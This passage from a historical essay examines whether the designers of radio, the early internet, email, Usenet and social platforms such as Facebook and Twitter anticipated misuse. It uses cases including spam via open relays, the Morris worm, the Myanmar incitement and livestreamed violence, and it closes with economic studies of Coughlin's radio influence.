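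Goebbels wanted the largest possible audience. In August 1933 the regime introduced the people's receiver, a simple set that manufacturers built to a common design and sold for 76 marks, well below the price of most radios. Macmillan gives 4.3 million registered sets in Germany in 1933 and about 9.1 million in 1938, an average gain of nearly a million a year and roughly double the average between 1925 and 1932. The cheap receiver can't account for all of this growth, because the economy was recovering and radio was spreading quickly elsewhere. Rubens (2025) reports in *Listening to the Listeners* that the number of people able to listen in Britain rose from about 150,000 in 1922 to 34 million in 1939. Economists have since tried to answer the separate question of how many Germans the broadcasts persuaded.

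Goebbels knew what he wanted radio for, so the idealized-user assumption does not apply to him. He still expected a particular kind of user, a loyal German who would listen to German stations. The people's receiver was weak, but at night it could often pick up foreign broadcasts. In September 1939 the regime made listening to them a crime, so by the government's definition a listener who tuned in to London was now misusing the radio.

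Diplomats had tried to prevent radio propaganda before then. In 1936, twenty-four years after Marconi's interview, members of the League of Nations drew up a convention against broadcasts that incited war. The danger was already obvious and the convention was a sensible response, but Germany, Italy and Japan did not join it.

### Television

Television's promoters repeated many of the hopes for radio. *The Story of Radio*, written when home television was beginning, looks forward to sets that will bring "the panorama of life" to the world's multitudes. In May 1961 Newton Minow, the new chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, invited broadcasters to watch their own stations for a whole day. He told them they would see a "vast wasteland" of game shows, formula comedies, violence and commercials. Most of what he listed was disappointing rather than a misuse of television, and viewers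 had chosen to watch it. The quiz shows of the 1950s are a better example of misuse, because some producers secretly gave contestants the answers.

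## The trusted users of the early internet and web

The internet let any connected computer send messages to any other, whereas a broadcaster needed a licence and a transmitter, and most of the audience could only listen. The internet grew out of the ARPANET, which the US Defense Department's research agency opened in 1969 to link computers at universities, contractors and military sites. Nobody could join without a military connection or a defence contract, so the network's engineers had some reason to think they knew their users.

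### Seven goals

David Clark, an MIT computer scientist, took charge of the internet's architecture in 1981. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, explained what he and his colleagues had been trying to do. Their overriding aim was to connect networks that already existed. Below that came seven goals, in order of importance:

1. Communication must continue even if networks or gateways (the machines that pass traffic between networks) are lost.
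2. The internet must support several types of service.
3. It must accommodate a variety of networks.
4. Different organisations must be able to manage their own parts.
5. It must be cost-effective.
6. Attaching a computer must take little effort.
7. The use of resources must be accountable.

Clark used "accountability" to mean keeping records of who had used how much of the network. He ranked it last because an army at war cares more about getting messages through than about billing, and he thought a commercial network would have reversed the order. Its low rank therefore doesn't show that the designers were unconcerned about wrongdoers.

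The list's omission of security is better evidence. In a commentary he added in 2013, Clark found it "somewhat odd" that the paper never used the word. The paper does mention a hostile environment, since the network was meant for military use, but its section on surviving failures never suggests that someone might cause them on purpose. When Clark drew up goals for a future internet around 2008, he put security first.

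The designers' top goal was for conversations to survive the loss of a gateway, and this also made them depend on users' computers. They kept the record of each conversation on the computers at either end, known as hosts, and stored none of it on the gateways. A gateway therefore had few ways to tell whether a host was behaving properly. Clark wrote in 1988 that the designers had tolerated this because the first experiments involved a few kinds of host that they could control, and that it had since caused serious trouble as the network grew. He was thinking of badly written software. He later commented that they had anticipated misbehaving hosts but "had no view as to how to think about it".

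Clark was looking back over fifteen years, so his list is weak evidence of what anyone expected in the 1970s. Engineers did leave evidence from that time in the Requests for Comments, a series of numbered, dated memos they circulated among themselves.

### Passwords and a worm

In December 1973, when the ARPANET was four years old, Bob Metcalfe, an engineer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote a memo titled *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*. Metcalfe (1973) complained that sites used to protecting their computers by locking the room had not adjusted to remote users. People chose passwords such as their first names, their initials or the host's name spelled backwards. Anyone with a phone number for one of the network's dial-in machines could connect without giving a name, and people posted the numbers publicly. Some callers had previously cheated the telephone company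 for fun.

In the preceding weeks, people who knew what they were risking had crashed at least two major hosts, and two Los Angeles high-school students had obtained the master password to a third. Metcalfe suspected that there were more break-ins than anyone knew about and that the number was growing. In 1995 he wrongly predicted that the internet would collapse the following year, but in 1973 he was mainly reporting things that had already happened.

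On 2 November 1988, less than three months after Clark's paper appeared, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It exploited flaws in two common programs and also spread between machines that were set up to accept each other's users without a password. It guessed weak passwords of the kind Metcalfe had warned about, such as people's names spelled forwards or backwards. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 of about 60,000 connected computers, but both figures are rough guesses.

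Morris had built in a check to stop the worm from infecting the same machine repeatedly, but he programmed it to ignore the check one time in seven. Machines filled up with copies and slowed to a stop. The break-ins were deliberate, and a court convicted him, but he seems not to have intended most of the damage.

HSToday's *A Flaw In the Design* reports that Clark was chairing a meeting of network engineers when the news broke, and that he grasped the internet's dark side then. Metcalfe's memo was nearly fifteen years old by that time. It is therefore more accurate to call break-ins underestimated than unforeseen, although nobody seems to have written down how many to expect.

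### The first junk mail

Jon Postel, who edited the memos for decades, pointed out in *On the Junk Mail Problem* (November 1975) that a host had no way to refuse messages. It had to read everything addressed to it, so another host that malfunctioned could swamp it. He proposed letting a host tell the network to discard messages from a particular source, perhaps after counting how many unwanted ones arrived in a given time.

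People sometimes credit Postel with predicting spam. CircleID's *The Root of All Email* (2008) says that he foresaw the blacklists that mail systems began to need twenty years later. Brett Watson, a reader, objected in a comment that Postel was writing about network messages in general rather than email, and that he had foreshadowed attacks that flood a machine with traffic. Watson was right about the text. Postel worried mainly about malfunction, though he also wanted hosts to be able to refuse sources that were "simply annoying".

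Gary Thuerk, a marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation, sent the first known bulk advertisement by email on 3 May 1978. He wanted to invite people on the west coast to see a new computer, so he and an engineer took their addresses from the printed ARPANET directory. CJR's *And that's the way it was* (2013) puts the number of recipients at 393. The mail program accepted only 320 addresses and put the rest in the body of the message, so they resent it to the people it had missed.

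Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* reproduces some of the replies. The major in charge of the network called the message a "flagrant violation" of the rule that the ARPANET was for official government business. Elizabeth "Jake" Feinler, who ran the network's information centre, thought advertising gave companies with access an unfair advantage over those without it. She urged users to police themselves before someone imposed controls on them. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT who had not received the message, couldn't imagine being bothered by it. He changed his mind after someone forwarded him a copy, mainly because of the enormous list of addresses at the top.

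Mark Crispin, at Stanford, made the best forecast. He agreed that advertising had no place on the ARPANET, but asked his colleagues to consider other, possibly commercial, networks. He could imagine junk mail there with "no way it could be prevented or stopped", and supposed that the ultimate solution was the delete command. He didn't say when junk mail would arrive or how much there would be, but he correctly predicted the kind of misuse and the difficulty of stopping it.

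Thuerk had warned his boss to expect some complaints. He signed the message with his own name, and the network's managers telephoned his boss, a former Air Force officer. Thuerk did not do it again. The reaction worked because everyone knew who Thuerk was and whom to call, and Templeton thinks it probably kept the problem away for years.

### How spam became nearly free

In August 1982 Postel published the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, the rules by which mail servers exchange messages. One of its features would put a message directly on the recipient's screen if that person was logged in. To send ordinary mail, a computer goes through these steps:

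1. It connects to a server and gives its own name.
2. It states whom the message is from.
3. It lists the recipients.
4. It sends one copy of the message.
5. The server delivers a copy to each recipient or passes it to another server that can.

The protocol did not require the server to verify the name or the sender's address. *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999) describes both as "easily and often forged". Only the recipients' addresses had to be real, because otherwise the mail could not be delivered. The server also had the caller's numerical network address, which was harder to fake.

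Many mail servers would relay messages for anybody, even when neither the sender nor the recipient used that server. Relaying was useful when sites ran incompatible mail systems and depended on neighbouring sites to pass messages along. Sendmail, the most common mail server program, relayed mail for anybody by default until 1998.

An open relay let a spammer send bulk email while uploading only a small fraction of the data himself. Suppose he wanted to send a 10-kilobyte advertisement to 10,000 people from a modem running at 28,800 bits per second, a typical speed in the mid-1990s. He would have to transmit 100 megabytes to send each copy himself, which would take almost eight hours. If a relay accepted 100 recipients at a time, he could upload the advertisement 100 times, about one megabyte plus the addresses, and finish in a few minutes. The relay would then send all 10,000 copies at its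 owner's expense.

Lindberg describes how spam burdened recipients and their providers. If all 10,000 recipients used the same provider, it had to find 100 megabytes of storage without warning, and forty such mailings would fill a state-of-the-art disk. Many customers paid for the time spent downloading the advertisement. Anyone who wrote back to protest usually ended up on more mailing lists. If an American spammer used a relay in Sweden to reach other Americans, suing him became extremely difficult.

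When sending messages is cheap, a few misusers can also affect everyone. The internet had 50 million users by 1995, according to an early network scientist's recollections in the Butler Eagle. If just 100 of them, or one in every 500,000, had each sent a million advertisements a day, users would have received an average of two a day.

Lindberg's main remedy was a simple rule that a server should accept a message only if the recipient belonged to one of its own domains or the server had authorised the caller. He did not expect this to end spam, because even if 99 per cent of servers adopted the rule, spammers would find the remaining one per cent.

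### Usenet's wait-and-see policy

Usenet was a collection of discussion groups that passed articles from one computer to another, at first by telephone. Its designers, graduate students in North Carolina, discussed abuse in writing before launch, which makes them an unusually good test case. In *Netnews*, Steven Bellovin (2023), one of the designers, reproduces the January 1980 announcement, which includes a warning that certain abuses "can be serious indeed", followed by the advice that "only experience will show what matters".

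They knew that anyone could forge an article from another site. They also knew about public-key cryptography, which lets a sender sign a message in a way others can check, but they could not work out how a reader would know which key belonged to whom. They decided to do nothing because they knew they were amateurs and thought false security was worse than none, so it is hard to call the decision naive.

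Their forecast of ordinary use was much worse. Bellovin expected one or two articles a day and never more than 100 sites, and he designed the article numbering accordingly. The announcement does not mention social conversation, because the students did not anticipate how much people would want to talk to strangers.

Usenet relied on manners instead of controls. Early users had accounts through universities and research laboratories, and Bellovin thinks they behaved because they were "more susceptible to pressure from above", rather than because they were better people. Even so, a neo-Nazi was posting in the 1980s, and later in the decade a self-described officer of a pro-paedophile organisation posted to a group about raising children until other users' anger made him stop.

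Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel were married immigration lawyers in Arizona, with no employer that their conduct could embarrass. On 12 April 1994 they advertised their help with the US green card lottery in more than 5,000 Usenet groups. Bellovin's original software showed readers an article only once, even if it appeared in several groups they followed. Canter and Siegel got round this by posting a separate copy in each group, so people who followed several groups saw the advertisement repeatedly.

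Furious users sent so many complaints that they overwhelmed the couple's internet provider, which closed the account. Thuerk had stopped sending spam after he was reprimanded, but Canter and Siegel said their advertisement had brought in $100,000 of business, and they published a book teaching others to do the same. Bellovin writes that waiting to see what went wrong "worked remarkably well for 20+ years". That figure seems too high, since Canter and Siegel's advertisement came after fourteen years.

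### An assault in a text world

LambdaMOO was a virtual house that Pavel Curtis opened to the public from Xerox's research centre around 1990. Visitors moved between rooms and talked by typing, and they could write small programs that added objects to the house. Julian Dibbell's article *A Rape in Cyberspace*, published in the Village Voice in December 1993, described how one user misused such a program.

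The user's character, Mr. Bungle, sat in the crowded living room one evening and ran a program called a voodoo doll, which displayed actions as though other people's characters were performing them. He used it to describe several characters in violent sexual acts, while the people who played them read the text and could not stop it. As with forged email, the system showed one person's words under another's name.

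The administrators had announced a few months earlier that they would no longer settle disputes between users. Dozens of users met to discuss Mr. Bungle but could not agree on what to do, so one administrator deleted the account on his own. Curtis then introduced petitions and binding votes. The man behind Mr. Bungle soon came back with a new character.

Curtis already knew about harassment, having noted in a 1992 paper that players with female characters often suffered it. But he does not seem to have foreseen this particular method. Users could build anything in LambdaMOO, which made it interesting but also let them build a voodoo doll. Expelling people worked poorly on such systems because, as Clark (2011) explains in *Introduction*, someone expelled from a service that requires no strong proof of identity can return under another name.

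### Physicists and everybody else

Tim Berners-Lee designed the web for an even more select group. In *Information Management: A Proposal* (1989), he addressed the loss of knowledge at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where people typically stayed for two years. He proposed a web of linked documents that colleagues could read from any computer. He put copyright enforcement and data security under the heading "Non requirements" and considered them secondary at CERN, where "information exchange is still more important than secrecy".

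So Berners-Lee had considered security, at least for documents, and gave a reason for setting it aside. The proposal does not discuss fraud or harassment, which had little relevance to a funding request for a laboratory's filing system. It is good evidence of the user he had in mind in 1989, but we can infer little from it about what he expected once CERN gave the web to the public in 1993.

In a 2019 letter marking the web's thirtieth anniversary, Tim Berners-Lee attributed its problems to three causes. The first was deliberate malice, such as state-sponsored hacking, crime and harassment. The second was systems with bad incentives, such as advertising that rewards clickbait and misinformation. The third was well-meant design with unintended effects, such as the angry, polarised tone of online discussion. Only the first is clearly misuse. He thought laws and code could reduce malice but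 not eradicate it, and he wanted companies to redesign the systems with bad incentives.

Tim Berners-Lee remains proud of having given the web away. His 2025 memoir, *This Is for Everyone*, puts much of the blame for the web's problems on large platforms that collect people's data and compete for their attention, and several founders of such platforms have voiced regrets. He may be right, but he also co-founded a company that sells technology for giving people control of their data, and it is easier for an inventor to blame later businesses than to blame his own design.

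### Was openness the mistake?

Some of the internet's engineers, including David Crocker, who helped write the early email standards, reject the criticism. CTVotersCount's *Net of Insecurity* quotes his remark that since "we don't know how to solve these problems today", it is silly to think anyone could have solved them thirty or forty years ago. A more moderate defence is that openness suited a small research network and that the mistake was failing to reconsider it as the network grew.

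This defence has a lot of merit. Clark concedes that email's designers were "perhaps a bit naive" about users' virtue, but he also attributes spam to two conscious decisions. The designers wanted anyone to be able to write to anyone, as on the telephone, and they disliked requiring an identity card to send mail. Clark still opposes building one compulsory identity check into the internet, because a bank needs to know who its customer is while a dissident may need to stay hidden. To the extent that the designers knew the risk and valued anonymity more, spam was misuse they accepted. But Clark was writing long afterwards, and he doesn't say how much spam they expected.

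The claim that the early network was a circle of trusted colleagues is weak, because Metcalfe's memo shows that outsiders were getting in by 1973. Crocker's argument is also too sweeping, since Lindberg's rule against relaying for strangers required no scientific advance and an engineer could have written it in 1982. The rule would have had a drawback, because even in 1999 Lindberg warned that a careless version might block legitimate messages from other mail systems. In 1982 that drawback probably outweighed a risk that had produced one notorious advertisement. It no longer did after Canter and Siegel, yet Sendmail kept relaying for strangers by default for another four years.

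A design also becomes harder to change as more people depend on it. The students who created Usenet began every article with the letter A so that they could change the format later, and a replacement spread rapidly in the early 1980s, when there were few sites to convert. Engineers revised the email standards in 2001 and 2008 but kept the core, and they added sender authentication through separate documents to avoid breaking existing systems. As another reader commented at CircleID, the standards are so successful that they have become almost impossible to change. Nobody could impose a redesign by the time spam justified one.

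Commercial pressure also delayed repairs. In the 1990s, a group of hackers called L0pht tried to interest the US government in computer security. According to the Lowy Institute, they argued that technology companies gained more from shipping products quickly than from making them safe. If the companies understood this, they were accepting misuse, and a better idea of their users would not have changed much.

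Companies that made the same choice decades later cannot say they were building for a research network. Zhang, in *Considering Social Factors in New Technologies*, gives the example of GitHub, a code-sharing site that opened in 2008. Anyone could add another user to a project without asking, which helped collaborators start quickly but also let harassers attach their targets' names to projects with offensive titles. GitHub fixed this by requiring the other person to accept an invitation. The fix was small, and the risk of letting strangers reach anyone without permission was already known from spam, but Zhang does not report whether anyone at GitHub had raised the problem before launch.

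## What the founders of social platforms expected

Facebook opened in 2004 and Twitter in 2006, ten or so years after Canter and Siegel had shown that people would abuse a free way to reach strangers. The founders of Facebook and Twitter had less excuse than the early internet's engineers for expecting everyone to behave. They also left better evidence of what they expected, because they had to explain themselves to investors while their companies were growing, and later to politicians and journalists.

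### A letter to investors

In February 2012, Facebook had 845 million monthly users and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a letter to investors about the company's purpose, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2012, *Facebook IPO*), named the printing press and television as inspirations. He wrote that they had made communication more efficient, and so had given more people a voice, encouraged progress and "brought us closer together", but he did not mention any harm people had done with them.

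Zuckerberg expected Facebook to expose people to a wider range of views, reward better businesses and make officials more accountable. He also predicted, without giving a date, that leaders would emerge in every country who were "pro-internet and fight for the rights of their people". He had written the first version of Facebook "because it was something I wanted to exist", a clear example of Akrich's I-methodology. He complained that the word "hacker" had an unfairly negative connotation, and said that the vast majority of the hackers he had met were idealists.

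The letter was part of Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), which also listed risks to the business. These included spammers, phishing, malware, payment fraud and outside developers who might mishandle users' data. The list does not mention incitement to violence or covert propaganda. Governments appear mainly as regulators and as censors who might block the site.

Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so their lawyers have a reason to include any risk they can think of. The omissions are some evidence that nobody at Facebook considered incitement a serious threat to the business. They are weaker evidence that nobody had thought of it, since the company might not have counted a massacre abroad as a business risk.

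Facebook did list the misuse of data among the risks it disclosed to investors. In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge researcher, made a personality quiz that about 300,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time also let him collect information about tens of millions of their friends, and he passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook restricted such access in 2014 and learned from journalists in 2015 what Kogan had done. It had left the access in place for two years after disclosing the risk, so it either underestimated this misuse or accepted it.

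The scandal brought Zuckerberg before Congress in April 2018. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2018), he called Facebook "an idealistic and optimistic company" that for most of its existence had focused on the good that connecting people can do. He admitted that it had not done enough to prevent harm. This is close to a confession of the idealized-user assumption, but a chief executive in trouble would also want to explain the failure this way, because people forgive optimism more easily than indifference.

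His account of Russian interference in the 2016 US election is more informative, because it describes what Facebook's security staff were looking for. They had known about Russian hacking and malware for years and detected several such threats before the vote. They were slower to notice the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that posed as ordinary users and published about 80,000 posts over two years. The staff had anticipated attacks by a hostile state, but they expected it to break into accounts rather than open its own.

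Zuckerberg put the number of Russian accounts and pages at about 470. Facebook had more than 2 billion users by 2018, so there was roughly one for every 4 million users. Their posts may still have appeared in the feeds of 126 million people, though this does not show that the posts changed anyone's vote.

### Free speech and the retweet

Twitter's leaders expected free speech in particular to do good. Evan Williams, a co-founder and former chief executive, told the New York Times in May 2017 that he had thought the world would automatically become a better place once everybody could speak freely. "I was wrong about that," he said (Calfas, 2017, *Twitter Founder Apologizes for Giving President Trump a Platform*). The company used to boast that it was the "free-speech wing of the free-speech party", and Fortune (2017) argued that its hands-off approach had encouraged abuse.

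Williams was apologising for whatever part Twitter played in electing Donald Trump. A candidate who posts messages to his followers isn't misusing Twitter, whatever one thinks of the messages, so the apology shows that Williams misjudged the effects of free speech, but not that he overlooked people who wanted to do harm. The company's boast also suggests that it tolerated some abuse on principle.

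He described a different mistake in another remark, which Longreads (2017) reproduces. Everyone who drives past a car crash looks at it, and an online system that treats looking as a request will try to supply more crashes. Such a system can greatly overstate the demand for harmful material, and can make that material common even if few people would have asked for it.

Chris Wetherell led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009. Before the button, anyone who wanted to repeat a message had to copy and paste it into a new one and type "RT" and the author's name. Wetherell told BuzzFeed News in 2019 that he had hoped making this easier would amplify people from under-represented communities. His colleagues talked about earthquakes and other emergencies, in which rapid sharing shows people at their best. He recalled that the team discussed what people would be sharing only two or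 three times.

BBC News' *Twitter's retweet inventor says idea was 'loaded weapon'* reports that Wetherell said nobody at Twitter anticipated how the retweet button would change people's behaviour. His own account reflects slightly worse on the team, because a few people did ask the right question and nobody pursued it. This is the clearest example of the idealized-user assumption that any of the platforms' builders has described, although he described it from memory.

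In 2014 participants in Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry, used retweets to coordinate attacks and spread false stories faster than their targets could answer them. The technologist Andy Baio collected 316,669 Gamergate tweets from a 72-hour period and found that 217,384 of them, or 69 per cent, were retweets. The campaign clearly relied on retweeting, but the figure would be more informative if compared with the share of retweets for an ordinary topic. Users had also been repeating each other's messages by hand before the retweet button existed. Wetherell raised his concerns with a small circle of engineers who worked on social media, and remembers one replying, "This is not something we need to think about."

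He was frightened that the harassers might not be a small, aberrant group, and that this "might be how people behave". If he is right, a forecast that multiplies the number of users by a fixed share of misusers will be too low, because a new feature can increase that share. For example, someone who would never have written an abusive message may pass one on if it takes only a click.

Wetherell still does not want to abolish the button, because he thinks people would then pay users with large followings to spread their messages. He would rather suspend retweeting for audiences that regularly amplify abuse. In 2019 WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, tried a simpler restriction. It let users forward a message to only five recipients at a time, and said that forwarding fell significantly.

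### Facebook in Myanmar

In his letter, Zuckerberg described a "huge need" to get everyone in the world connected. In Myanmar, fewer than 1 per cent of the population had a smartphone or home internet in 2009. The country began to open up in 2011 after decades of military rule, and by 2018 it had about 20 million Facebook users, roughly as many as it had internet users. Most mobile phones came with Facebook already installed. Shop owners often set up the buyer's account too, and some used what they knew about the account for extortion.

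These figures come from BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to examine the platform's effects in Myanmar, but BSR kept control of the text. BSR's staff consulted about 60 people and groups during two visits. Some of what they heard matched Zuckerberg's hopes, since Facebook had introduced millions of people to ideas about democracy and human rights and had given activists somewhere to learn.

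A minority of users were inciting violence, particularly against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in western Myanmar. Organised groups appeared to be running fake accounts and news pages to spread hatred for political gain. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

Local organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012, the year of the letter to investors, and by 2014 reporters were linking rumours on social media to mob violence. One person told BSR that Facebook took real action only after four years of appeals, when an open letter from local groups attracted attention. In mid-2018 the company still had no staff in the country.

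Facebook had already listed incitement as a kind of misuse. Its rules prohibited hate speech, and the people BSR consulted thought the rules were "mostly fine" but badly enforced. The company lacked people who understood the local language and politics. Its reply, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), also explains that most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, an encoding of Burmese letters that is incompatible with the international standard. This made hateful posts harder for software to detect and for users to report.

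In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook found only 13 per cent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before somebody reported it. It relied on its users to report the rest, but according to BSR, many of them did not understand how to use a browser or judge what they read online. Local organisations did much of the reporting, and one complained that Facebook seemed to have outsourced the job to people without the resources to do it.

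Facebook's response came late but was substantial. In August 2018 it banned 20 military individuals and organisations. In the third quarter of that year it acted on some 64,000 pieces of hate speech, 63 per cent of which it found itself. By November it had 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages, or about one for every 200,000 users. Warofka accepted that Facebook had not done enough before 2018, but pointed out that it could not fix the country's laws or ethnic conflicts alone.

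BSR agreed and warned against overestimating Facebook's role in abuses for which the army and government were mainly responsible. It did not try to measure how much violence Facebook had added, which would require statistical studies.

Facebook almost certainly knew about the danger after 2012. It may have thought the warnings were exaggerated, or believed them and put growth first. Its six years without local staff are consistent with either explanation, and no estimate from inside the company has settled the question. Greed alone doesn't fully explain its conduct, because Facebook had told investors it would spend money in countries where it didn't expect to earn much soon.

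In its assessment, BSR also expected Myanmar's 2020 election to be a flashpoint for hate speech and incitement, and one person it consulted told Facebook to prepare for "massive chaos and manipulation". Voting that November was largely peaceful, and the chaos came in February 2021, when the army alleged fraud and seized power. The warning about the campaign looks too strong, but Facebook had spent two years preparing for it, so the warning may have helped to prevent the trouble BSR expected.

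### Facebook Live

Facebook opened its live video service to all users in April 2016. Zuckerberg compared it to having a television camera in your pocket and wanted people to share raw, spontaneous moments. By the following spring, people were using Facebook to show "suicides, beatings and murder, in real time", according to a New York Times article quoted in Portland Mercury (2017).

This should not have surprised anyone who knew the history of live video. In 2008 a teenager in Florida killed himself in front of an audience on Justin.tv, an earlier streaming site. Facebook had made some preparations. Viewers could report a broadcast while it was live, and the company kept staff on call to respond.

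A ban on showing violence would have been too broad. In July 2016 Diamond Reynolds began streaming moments after a police officer in Minnesota shot her partner, Philando Castile, and millions of people saw the video. BSR raised the same problem about Myanmar, where removing violent posts could also remove evidence of abuses. Facebook therefore needed people to judge individual broadcasts quickly, and in May 2017 Zuckerberg promised to add 3,000 reviewers to the existing 4,500.

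On 15 March 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 51 people at two mosques and streamed part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast as it happened and that none of them reported it. The first report arrived 12 minutes after it ended. Over the next 24 hours the company removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked about 1.2 million of these at upload, so about 300,000 got onto the site.

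Facebook had expected some people to broadcast violence, but it relied on viewers to be shocked and report it. Some of those watching may have been sympathisers, and others may not have known what they were seeing. The company had idealized the audience more than the broadcaster. In May 2019 it began suspending people from Live after a single serious violation of its rules. This policy relied less on viewers, but it could stop only people who had already broken a rule.

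### Two hours on Twitter

Twitter's lists let a user sort accounts into groups. BBC News' *Twitter u-turn on new abuse tool* (2017) gives "friends I've met" and "video gamers" as typical examples. Twitter notified people when someone added them to a list, so harassers put their targets on lists with insulting names that the targets would see in the notification.

Twitter was trying to solve this problem on 13 February 2017 when it stopped notifying people that they had been added to lists, which let harassers compile their lists in secret. Engadget's *Twitter briefly stops notifying people when they're on lists* (2017) explained that someone who knew she was on a harasser's list had a better chance of reporting the abuse before it became unbearable. One security commentator called the change "blinding the vulnerable" and suggested that Twitter let people remove themselves from lists instead.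 Twitter restored the notifications after two hours and called the change a misstep.

The designers seem to have assumed that harassers wanted only to annoy their targets, and that the target's problem was an unpleasant message. They did not consider that harassers might use the list to organise campaigns. The critics knew how such campaigns worked, from experience or study, so they did not need data to find the flaw.

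Twitter's failures over harassment may not all have come from a lack of imagination. New Design Congress cites current and former employees who described a company-wide lack of interest in deploying solutions that colleagues had already developed. If they were right, much of the abuse on Twitter was misuse that the company accepted.

### Deaths as a price of growth

In June 2016, Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president who had helped build its news feed, posted an internal memo titled "The Ugly". Days earlier, a man had been shot dead in Chicago while streaming on Facebook Live. Bosworth wrote that someone might die because Facebook had exposed them to bullies, or in a terrorist attack coordinated with its tools. Facebook connected people anyway, he wrote, because it believed that anything that connected more of them was good in itself. He used this belief to justify some of the company's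 more questionable growth methods.

Bosworth's memo leaked in March 2018. He said he had written it to start an argument and had not agreed with it even then. Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it. Twelve days after the leak, Zuckerberg described the company to Congress as idealistic and optimistic.

The memo makes it hard to believe that Facebook's leaders couldn't imagine people using the platform to kill. But Bosworth wrote it twelve years after Facebook opened, so it is little evidence of what the founders first expected. He also imagined individual deaths without estimating how many there might be, and someone who accepts a few deaths in a hypothetical argument can still badly underestimate what is happening in Myanmar.

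The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 on other internal research, a 2016 Facebook presentation which found that 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups came from the company's own recommendations. Facebook replied that it had learned a lot since 2016 and was no longer the same company. Joining a group does not by itself harm anyone, but the finding made it hard for Facebook to regard extremism as something that users simply brought with them. Some of the best-known research that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 is less relevant here, because it concerned teenagers who felt worse about their bodies after using Instagram, which can happen without misuse.

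### What "unintended" excuses

Parvin and Pollock show how the phrase "unintended consequences" can excuse a foreseen harm. In a composite of several conversations they have had, an enthusiast for "smart cities" praises a system that clears traffic for ambulances. A feminist scholar raises surveillance, hacking and the long wait at the hospital. The enthusiast replies that there are always unintended consequences, and considers the matter closed. Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick". He admits that problems exist but claims authority over only a small part of the system, so that the rest is someone else's job.

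Facebook's filing to investors fits their argument well. In it, the company warned that its emphasis on moving quickly "may result in unintended outcomes". The warning protected Facebook from disappointed shareholders but did not commit it to doing anything for people who got hurt.

Their argument is less useful for deciding which harms a builder should have foreseen. The scholar in their example raises at least half a dozen reasonable objections but does not say how likely any of them is. An engineer who took every such list seriously would still have to decide which harm to address first. Parvin and Pollock also do not count the warnings about harms that never happen. They are right that builders should not present a known danger as a surprise, but the fact that someone mentioned a harm does not necessarily mean that everyone should have expected it.

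The platforms' best defence is that nobody had ever run anything so large. BSR accepted that enforcing Facebook's rules posed difficulties "of a nature and scale never previously addressed by companies or governments". In *The Hardest Part Is Always People*, González-Bailón (2026) blames founders for hubris, but also thinks that social behaviour is hard to foresee because people decide for themselves what a technology is for. She notes that two former Meta executives, Nick Clegg and Sarah Wynn-Williams, selected recollections for their memoirs that tell very different stories about the company, which is a good reason to be wary of any insider's account of what it knew.

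Scale explains why Facebook could not read every post, and why it was slow to notice 470 Russian accounts and pages among 2 billion users. It is a poor excuse for Myanmar, where residents had told the company what was happening and a hundred reviewers made a visible difference within a year. Growth was also what Facebook had forecast most confidently. Its 2012 filing set out plans to expand in every region, and more users would bring more misusers even if their share stayed the same. Twitter's designers could have discovered the flaw in their change to lists by showing it to a few people who had been harassed.

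## Statistical studies of how much harm mass media caused

It is hard to measure how much harm a new medium causes, because people choose what they read and hear. If people who used a medium behaved worse than people who did not, the two groups may already have differed beforehand. Antisemites were presumably more eager than other Americans to listen to Charles Coughlin in 1938, so finding that his listeners were antisemitic would not show that he had made them so.

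Economists and political scientists avoid this problem by comparing places instead of people. They look for cases where a medium reached one place but, by accident, not a similar one, such as when a hill blocked a radio signal or a fault cut off the internet. If the two places were alike beforehand and differ afterwards, the medium probably caused the difference. The comparison can show whether the harm was large enough that the medium's builders should have cared, but it can't show what they expected.

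### Coughlin's signal

Wang (2021), in *Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion*, studied the presidential election of 1936, when Coughlin was attacking Franklin Roosevelt on the radio. The analysis starts from the 33 stations that carried the programme. An engineering model predicts how strong their signal was in each county, given the hills and mountains in the way, and then how strong it would have been if the ground were perfectly smooth. Both figures go into one equation:

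Roosevelt's vote share = β × actual signal + γ × smooth-ground signal + other features of the county + error

The smooth-ground signal accounts for the transmitter's power and its distance from the county, so β measures the effect of the obstacles in between, which had no obvious connection with politics.

Roosevelt's share of the vote was about 2.4 percentage points lower where the signal was one standard deviation stronger (a standard deviation measures how much counties typically differed). In the most Catholic quarter of counties, the gap was about 3.4 points. Signals from stations that did not carry Coughlin made no detectable difference. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states, and if Coughlin's signal had been one standard deviation stronger everywhere, he would have lost only one more state, New Hampshire. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang estimated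 that Coughlin had persuaded about 28 per cent of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt, compared with a persuasion rate of about 11 per cent for Fox News in an earlier study.

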